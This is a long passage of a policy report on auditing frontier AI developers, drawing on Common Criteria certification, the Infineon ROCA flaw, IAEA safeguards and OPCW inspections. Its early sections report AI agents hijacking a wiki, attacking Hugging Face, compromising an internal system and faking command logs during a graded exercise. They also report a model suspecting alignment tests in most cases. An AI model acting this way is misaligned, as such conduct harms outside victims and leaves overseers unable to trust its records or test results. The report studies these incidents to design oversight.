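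A swarm of OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not disclose the hijacking until Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents and said it was working with dozens of regulators (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

METR had no legal right to any evidence. Hugging Face could ask the police to investigate, and it recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, but a victim's logs show only what an intruder did, not why. Australia depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider compulsory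 reporting with deadlines. In November the government announced that it would set up a safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, probably has the strongest legal route to the evidence. It sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported that the state regards the Hugging Face attack as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In an American lawsuit each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. Germany and Australia, where other victims were, have no comparable power over the company. But lawsuits are slow, and courts often keep sensitive material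 confidential.

### The Anthropic assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concerns a more gradual danger. If AI speeds up AI research, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test them. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

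Readers can conclude that a competent outsider saw the internal data, reached this estimate and was willing to publish it. Because they cannot retrace the estimate or judge whether a second evaluator would agree, their confidence in the finding depends on how much they trust METR.

METR's record is some evidence that it does not merely try to please the companies that host it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the wording of its questions.

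Someone also needs to judge whether each redaction is justified. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted version. The report on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had not examined whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A second auditor with the same unredacted material could check both the estimate and the redactions without having to publish anything a competitor could use.

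### Models that suspect a test

Even with full access to records, auditors could not be sure what a good test result means. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

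Suppose that a model goes through 1,000 tests without misbehaving once. If the tests resemble real use, an auditor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean results in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Suppose all 1,000 results are still clean, but the model suspected a test in 960 of the cases and behaves better when it suspects one. Only the other 40 cases show how it acts when it suspects nothing, so *n* = 40 and the limit rises to about 7%.

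This is a pessimistic reading of the British figure, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. But a model may also suspect a test without writing that down, so there might have been suspicion in the 40 cases too. A fail is still more informative than a pass, although a model could treat an obviously artificial scene as a game and do things it would not do elsewhere.

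OpenAI's agents knew in July 2026 that they were doing a graded exercise, but they still behaved badly. They worked hard to fake the record of their commands but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Passing a test may therefore show only that a model met the requirements it believed were being checked.

### What a safety audit has to reach

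Incidents give auditors evidence that tests were not designed to produce. The Decoder describes a proposal by METR that companies systematically log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this, or at least review the company's work. Investigations would then be a regular part of auditing, rather than something a company agrees to after a scandal.

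The July attack also shows that auditors would have to examine the models a company uses internally, without waiting for a product to go on sale. Tests of OpenAI's public products would have missed the model behind most of the attack. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that only a small number of its staff used that model, for internal research.

Developers have to store raw logs where agents cannot change them, and keep them long enough to search later. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach almost two months afterwards only because it still had the records. Auditors also need computing power and an AI model from somebody other than the company they are auditing, since people alone could not have read the July transcripts in the time available.

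Incident records matter because small faults can together be a warning. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May, and an outage in early July after agents compromised an internal system. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. An auditor reading the incident log in June might have asked why agents kept finding ways to talk to each other.

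Staff can explain records that outsiders misread and mention incidents that are not in the files an auditor requested. Employees knew about the German wiki for weeks before the public did. An auditor with the right to interview them in private might have heard about it before Reuters did.

### Why developers limit access

OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the quotations and cutting an explanation of how its research model was trained. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is also a safety concern if a faster race is more dangerous. Both concerns are reasons to publish less, and neither company used them to keep METR from seeing the material. A regulator could receive the full report in confidence while the public got a shorter one. That would be harder to arrange internationally, because some readers of the full report would come from countries with their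 own AI companies.

Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents anyone from testing whether a proposed fix works. A supervised test on isolated computers might address both concerns, though after July an auditor would want good evidence that the computers were truly isolated. METR itself omitted the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. Victims may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but that doesn't justify failing to inform them.

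The strongest objection is that scrutiny discourages openness. A company that invites investigators may give its critics, or a state's lawyers, evidence to use against it, and California's suit could make other developers more reluctant to invite them. METR evidently felt this pressure when drafting its report. But the objection applies mainly to voluntary access. If the law required an outside investigation after every serious incident, developers could not avoid one by staying silent, and investigators would not have to worry about being invited back.

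## Security: the Common Criteria system for certifying products

METR and OpenAI had to work out the terms of their investigation from scratch. A company that makes chips, firewalls or printers, by contrast, can get an outside check of its products' security through a procedure that dozens of governments already share. The procedure follows the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

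### From security target to certificate

In 2012 the German manufacturer Infineon put its M7892 B11 chip through this procedure. It sold the chip for uses such as government documents and payment cards.

Infineon first wrote a security target, a document that names the exact product, lists the threats it should resist and describes its security functions. Evaluators judge the product against this document, so a manufacturer can reduce what it has to prove by claiming less.

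A protection profile limits that freedom. It is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, and buyers can insist that a product meet it. Infineon's security target followed a 2007 profile for smart-card chips. Profiles take time to write. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the group responsible for printers and copiers released its first public draft in September 2021 and the finished profile in October 2022.

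Next, Infineon engaged TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory approved by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The laboratory studied the design and tested the chip. BSI runs the national scheme, so it monitored the laboratory's work, checked that the result was comparable with other evaluations, and issued the certificate with a public report. In that report, BSI (2012) warns that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

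Each certificate states an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as its documents describe. By EAL4 it also examines source code, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical methods to verify the design. Infineon's chip reached EAL6, with an extra requirement on how the company fixes flaws. Like the AI assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, an EAL indicates how thoroughly an evaluator checked the claims, so a product with modest claims can still reach a high level.

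### Which countries accept a certificate

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept each other's certificates instead of repeating the tests. The arrangement had 36 members in August 2025. Half issued certificates and the rest only accepted them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Turkey and Qatar among the issuers. Neither China nor Russia was among the 36. ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)* (2026) announced that more members would sign in September 2026.

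Members accept each other's certificates only up to a limit, which was originally EAL4. A new version of the arrangement lowered the general limit to EAL2 in 2014. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that the limit is still EAL4 for products that follow a "collaborative" protection profile, written by an international group that the members endorse. Infineon's EAL6 chip therefore counted as EAL4 in Canada or Japan in 2012, and as EAL2 when BSI certified it again in 2020. A smaller group of European countries accepted it at its full level. Evaluations at higher levels depend more on a laboratory's skill and judgement, which a foreign government can't easily check.

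Members may also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information. Many governments treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, so the same exception in an AI agreement could exclude the systems that other countries most want audited.

The European Union now has its own version, the EUCC, which is replacing national schemes. It uses the same criteria but sorts certificates into two levels, "substantial" and "high", and all member states must recognise them. The testing company atsec announced in February 2025 that it was the first body accredited under the scheme. By mid-2026 France was issuing five-year EUCC certificates, according to *Common Criteria*, part of sec-certs' searchable certificate database. Švenda (2025) argues in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* that the EUCC has "changed little" so far, and points out that detailed evaluation reports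 are still secret.

### The flaw in Infineon's chips

In January 2017, Petr Švenda and other researchers discovered that software in many Infineon chips produced weak RSA keys. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting data and signing documents. Each user has a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who works out the primes can sign as that user, so the primes must be unpredictable.

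Searching for large primes is slow on a small chip. Infineon's software took a shortcut and looked only at numbers of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes, "mod" means the remainder after division, and *k* and *a* vary from key to key. Numbers of this form are never divisible by the small primes in *M*, which saves many failed attempts. But the formula also rules out most primes.

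For example, if *M* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime divided by *M* can leave any of 48 remainders, but Infineon's formula allows only 12 of them. In real keys, *M* is the product of dozens of primes, and the formula allows only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders. An attacker can search that fraction and use a known mathematical technique to recover the rest of the prime.

According to Švenda, breaking a properly random 2,048-bit key would take about 6.4 quadrillion processor-years, compared with about 140 for an Infineon key. A thousand processors could break the Infineon key in about seven weeks. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of breaking an Infineon key at $20,000 to $40,000 for 2,048 bits and $40 to $80 for 1,024 bits. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the card.

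The chips were in 800,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to log in and sign documents across nearly 5,000 services. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the worldwide total at a billion chips or more. The researchers told Infineon about the vulnerability on 1 February 2017 and the public on 16 October. Estonia learned of it from researchers, because neither the vendors nor the international warning channels had told it. Estonia could repair the cards remotely, partly because they also contained other cryptographic software.

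### Why evaluators missed it

Nemec and colleagues found that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 and above. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) identifies the faulty software as version 1.02.013 of Infineon's library. The 2012 certificate for the M7892 chip lists that version. Infineon put the library in several chips, so Estonia's cards may have used a different chip.

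One defence is that the flaw was outside the certificate's scope. The security company RSA argued in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) that a certificate covers only what the security target describes, which may leave out closely related functions. That is correct in general, but it probably doesn't excuse this evaluation, because the index of the chip's security target in sec-certs' *Infineon Security Controller M7892 B11* includes the code for a requirement on generating keys.

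German law may be part of the explanation. When BSI recertified the chip, it stated that, under the law governing the office, its vulnerability rating did not cover algorithms suitable for encryption or Infineon's implementation of them (BSI, 2020). If the same limit applied in 2012, the laboratory may have had less reason to examine the RSA software closely.

The testing method probably mattered more. An Infineon key looks normal by itself, because its primes are prime and its signatures work. Švenda's team saw the pattern only because it had generated more than 60 million keys with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card, and compared their statistics. The team had no access to Infineon's design. An evaluator with that access might have questioned the formula, but Švenda says laboratories have too little time to understand a product fully. They must also choose between a tough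 analysis and keeping the manufacturer as a customer.

The system also gives manufacturers a reason to withhold designs and sample cards from outsiders, because evaluators rate an attack as more difficult when these are hard to obtain. Researchers who ask for samples of Estonia's later card are refused or have to sign an agreement that prevents them from publishing.

Švenda lists 26 publicly reported weaknesses in smart cards and similar hardware since 1996. Academics or independent firms found 21 of them, and evaluation laboratories helped find only two. The list understates what laboratories find, because the public never hears about flaws that a manufacturer fixes before certification. But it shows that outsiders find many flaws that certification misses. One entry is EUCLeak, a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software that was reported in 2024 and requires physical access to the device.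 NinjaLab, the firm that found it, counted about 80 high-level evaluations that had missed it over 14 years.

Sharing certificates can spread a mistake. Sec-certs lists passports, smart cards and other products certified in France, South Korea, Norway and Turkey whose documents refer to the M7892 certificate, though some may not have used the faulty function. If twenty governments relied on one audit of an AI developer, they would save a lot of money, but they would all miss any problem the auditors missed. They could reduce that risk by spending some of the savings on a second team that uses different methods.

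### Payment, delay and new versions

The manufacturer usually pays the laboratory. SC Magazine UK's *ROCA the role of key generation and decrypting of private keys* (2017) says that vendors routinely push laboratories to work faster. Defenders can reply that a government body monitors each evaluation, and that a laboratory that cuts corners risks losing its approval. But Švenda notes that the government bodies do no testing of their own, so they might not notice a superficial analysis.

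Evaluation takes months and needs specialised staff, so a manufacturer has to expect enough sales to justify it. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its developers and buyers had shown little demand, and because it thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole. It still accepts other countries' certificates. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021. An arrangement like this works only while enough members are willing to do the evaluations.

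A certificate applies to one version of a product, so after a security update, buyers may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired but uncertified one. The usual remedy is to evaluate only the changes. For example, BSI reused results from 2018 when it recertified Infineon's chip in 2020. Since June 2019, the arrangement has moved certificates to an archive after five years. BSI's 2020 report requires the certificate holder to report vulnerabilities immediately, a requirement missing from the corresponding part of the 2012 report.

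The 2020 certificate still lists version 1.02.013 of the library as an option. A buyer would have to read the accompanying documents to learn which of its functions are safe to use.

A certificate is still reasonable evidence that a product resists the attacks evaluators know to try. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* recommends certified products because accredited laboratories have checked the manufacturers' claims and because such products reduce the risk of a breach. Švenda also credits manufacturers, laboratories and governments with raising the minimum standard.

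### What a security audit of an AI developer would examine

The Common Criteria are better suited to a chip that stays the same for years than to a service that changes every week. The group adapting them to cloud computing published its first guidance only in February 2024. A frontier AI developer is even harder to evaluate, because the auditor would have to examine the company and its suppliers as well as its software.

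The best-known standard for this purpose comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional | Several weeks, $10,000 |
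| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 would take at least five years to reach and require help from governments. In February 2025 Google DeepMind began using RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

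RAND's levels describe how strong the defences are, while an assurance level describes how well somebody has checked them. An auditor should report both. If a developer says it has reached SL4 but has had only a few weeks of outside review, other governments have little reason to believe it.

An auditor would find out how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only way out is a connection limited to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. The auditor could test the limit by trying to move out a dummy file of the same size.

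The auditor would also test what insiders can do, for example by asking a cooperating employee to try to copy restricted files. This test should now also cover AI agents, since OpenAI's agents took control of an internal system in July 2026.

Suppliers include cloud providers, chip manufacturers and contractors. The Common Criteria offer a useful precedent for auditing them. BSI's 2020 report names the city where Infineon made the chip and mentions that production and distribution sites had changed since the previous certification. An AI auditor could keep a similar list of data centres and visit some of them.

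Tampering with training is the hardest of these risks to detect. As with Infineon's keys, every output an auditor samples may look normal. The auditor would therefore need records of where the training data came from, who could change it, and whether the recorded training run produced the model in use.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is little evidence of how a model behaves, because the standard covers only how a company manages AI, just as ISO 9001 covers how it manages quality. The company sets an AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A certifier then checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them. The standard has to suit a hospital as well as a chatbot company, so it sets no maximum error rate and does not specify an attacker that the company must be able to stop. Two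 developers could therefore both be certified while accepting very different risks.

Such a certificate can still help an auditor, because a company that records its decisions is easier to examine. But few countries have the means to issue one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that nearly all the accreditation bodies for the standard, and the certifiers they accredit, are in the Global North.

### The auditor as a target

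An auditor that examines several developers may hold the secrets of all of them. In 2017 the accounting firm Deloitte confirmed that hackers had broken into its email system, which contained messages from clients.

Suppose that five AI developers each have a 2% chance per year of having their secrets stolen. On average, one company's secrets are stolen every ten years. If an auditor keeps copies from all five and has the same 2% chance of being robbed, the average rises to one company's secrets every five years. The chance of all five companies' secrets being stolen in the same year rises from about one in 300 million, if the break-ins are independent, to about one in fifty. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a shared auditor needs to be much harder to rob than its clients, or else keep much less of their secret information.

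Keeping less of the evidence is probably easier. An auditor can check how a developer protects its weights without having a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI model summarise records too sensitive to share. But if the auditor keeps no copy of the evidence, a second auditor can't recheck it unless the developer has to preserve it. The auditor would also have to trust the model that wrote the summaries.

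### Which governments hear first

An auditor that finds a serious weakness has to decide whom to tell. In the Infineon case, researchers told the manufacturer first, worked with it and other affected companies for months, and then published a warning with free tools for testing keys.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a different approach to a recent discovery. On 5 December 2026, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government coordinated their response.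 The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States.

Both companies normally make some of this work public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks affected no system in use.

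There is a good reason to keep a weakness secret when it affects systems in use. Bernstein and Lange treat the Infineon flaw as a case study in how quickly someone can develop an attack from a limited disclosure. The companies also gave the public useful advice to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that do not share the weaknesses.

But other governments can't tell which of their certified products are affected. According to BSI's reports, a certificate confirms a product's assurance as of the date of certification, and resistance to new attacks needs a fresh assessment. A certification body can't properly assess a product's resistance to an attack without knowing what the attack is. Governments may also have a reason to keep what they learn secret, because they can use an unrepaired weakness for spying. The US National Security Agency runs the American certification scheme, and Canada's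 and Spain's schemes also belong to intelligence agencies.

An international audit agreement could require members to disclose a weakness to every certificate-issuing country at the same time. Under the Common Criteria, that would mean telling 18 governments, any of which might leak the weakness or exploit it before the others had replaced their systems.

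## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

Companies apply for Common Criteria certificates voluntarily, whereas weapons inspectors have the harder job of checking governments that may be hiding something. However, treaties give these inspectors rights of entry that no AI auditor has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, polices a complete ban on chemical weapons, partly by inspecting private chemical plants. People who want an international AI auditor usually cite the IAEA as a model, although the OPCW has more experience with companies' trade secrets.

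### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

A government first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where. It also sends the agency the design of any new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors can compare the building with the design at any time until the plant closes for good.

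The operator of each plant keeps a ledger of its nuclear material and periodically measures what is there. The opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal the measured closing stock. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports and take their own measurements.

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything on each visit, so they put tamper-proof seals on containers and install cameras. In 2014 they applied more than 23,000 seals and had more than 2,600 monitoring systems running, according to the IAEA (2015). Safeguards cost about €163 million that year.

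According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, routine inspections are the most common of several kinds. They may come without warning, but they cover only agreed points through which nuclear material should flow. The agency can ask for a special inspection if it decides that a government's information is inadequate. It asked North Korea for one in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

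The agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can find a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members uses a veto. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can withdraw technical help or suspend a country's privileges as a member.

Those five permanent members are also the countries the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, they have made voluntary agreements that cover civilian material and sites. They choose which sites to offer for inspection, and their weapons programmes stay closed to inspectors.

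### How much plutonium a plant can lose track of

The agency measures missing material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

A bomb can require less nuclear material than the IAEA's "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would need about twice as many inspections, and it is short of money, so member states treat any change as a political matter. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued for cutting the figures for weapons-usable material to about one-eighth. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant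 quantity of such material within a month, but Cochran pointed out that a well-prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days.

Japan's Rokkasho plant should produce about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 1% as the expected measurement error for this type of plant. For Rokkasho, that is 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities, so the plant's records could easily be off by that much even if nobody has taken any plutonium.

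An inspector who treated every gap as a theft would constantly accuse honest operators. The usual compromise accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, which puts the alarm at 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of catching a theft, it would have to be twice that size:

2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate of 246 kg for Rokkasho. If inspectors balanced the material accounts every month, and the error shrank in proportion to the material handled, they could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg in any one month, which is still enough for more than two bombs.

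Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes several shortfalls. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the shortfall had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because plutonium powder had stuck to the equipment. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the powder, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg. At the Sellafield site in Britain, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium for several months before anyone noticed in 2005. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the staff who kept the plutonium accounts gave the first warning.

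Accounting is therefore useful but not enough on its own. According to *Data*, a page by the Japanese campaign group CNIC, the Japanese government says in its own defence that seals and surveillance supplement the accounting. A camera on the only exit may rule out a theft too small for the measurements to show.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Accounting also works only for material that a state has declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and for years inspectors had found nothing wrong at its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly but where they were entitled to see only the declared parts. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed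 trucks taking enrichment equipment away from another site.

The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to accept. A country that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on its nuclear research and its manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples elsewhere, because dust on a wall may contain traces of enriched uranium that the operator never declared.

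These powers let the agency check what a government has declared and look for what it has left out. But Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the powers could not guarantee the discovery of every hidden activity.

An AI auditor who tests only the models a company lists is in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha, and could miss an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The auditor would need the right to look for such models and a way to find them without the company's help.

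### Iran in 2026

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

Iran has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. At the IAEA Board's meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment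 plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is increasingly concerned about a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect.

Just before the first strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have been unable to check where the stockpile is for almost a year and a half.

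Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November the agency was asking for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

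The legal right to inspect has not gotten inspectors in, but it has made the refusal to admit them a breach that other governments can act on. By contrast, OpenAI broke no rule when it limited what METR could see.

Iran's excuse is convenient, but the worry behind it isn't absurd, because an accurate list of nuclear sites could also serve as a list of targets. Inspections have also been used as cover for spying. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked on the UN teams looking for weapons in Iraq. A register of the world's largest AI data centres would raise the same fear, especially because some strategists propose threatening rivals' data centres to deter a race for superintelligence.

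### Reactor safety is mostly a matter of advice

The agency's binding inspections check whether states have diverted nuclear material to weapons. They do not establish whether a reactor is safe to run or whether thieves could get into a plutonium store. Lyman notes that preventing theft by non-state groups is outside the agency's formal authority and is each government's responsibility.

For safety and physical security, the agency mainly offers peer reviews. A government invites a team of foreign experts, who typically spend two or three weeks at a power station or with the national regulator. They compare what they find with the agency's standards and make recommendations, which the government can ignore. In 2007 a review team advised Japan to clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. Japan had not reorganised them by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it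 replaced them the following year.

Treaties on reactor safety and on protecting nuclear material bind their members. But they rely on national regulators and on reports that governments discuss with each other, so no international inspector can order a dangerous reactor to close.

Most of what an AI audit would cover, including accidents, stolen model weights and misbehaving agents, corresponds to the advisory half of the IAEA's work.

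### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies equally to its 193 members, none of which may keep chemical weapons. Enforcing it requires monitoring ordinary industry, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can also be made into mustard gas.

The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to risk. Firms that handle more than a set amount declare it to their government, which passes the declaration to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check that the declarations are right and that nobody is making the most dangerous chemicals. Plants get two to five days' notice, depending on their type, and most visits last one to four days.

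In the years just before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year. Roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, although they visit riskier plants more often. An AI auditor would have far fewer companies to cover but would need to visit them more often than that.

A system called managed access protects trade secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides has nothing to do with weapons. The inspectors' chemical analysers can also run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reveals nothing else about it. AI auditors could similarly use a sealed program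 to search a developer's training data for material on nerve agents, for instance, and report only whether it found any.

The convention also has an annex on confidentiality. Staff see only the information they need, inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a separate commission settles disputes over leaks. The chemical industry helped negotiate these rules and accepted them. Other industries have been less willing. American drug companies, for example, lobbied in the 1990s against similar inspections for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

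If one member of the OPCW suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough to move a lot of evidence.

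No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. Governments have preferred milder procedures. For example, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well an inspection would work against a government determined to obstruct it.

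The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and a Senate condition bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If Congress attached similar terms to an AI treaty, the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, could keep inspectors out of any of them.

### What an "IAEA for AI" could count

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) sets out a detailed plan for an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. Countries would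 have a strong reason to join, because members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The agency would inspect companies and their sites directly, whereas a rival plan would have an international body certify national regulators.

Chips are the easiest things to count. A few companies make and buy most of the advanced ones, and Belfield thinks a useful register could begin with reports from six firms. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders will not pick them up. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months by falsifying shipping documents.

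Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. But inspectors cannot tell from power use alone whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

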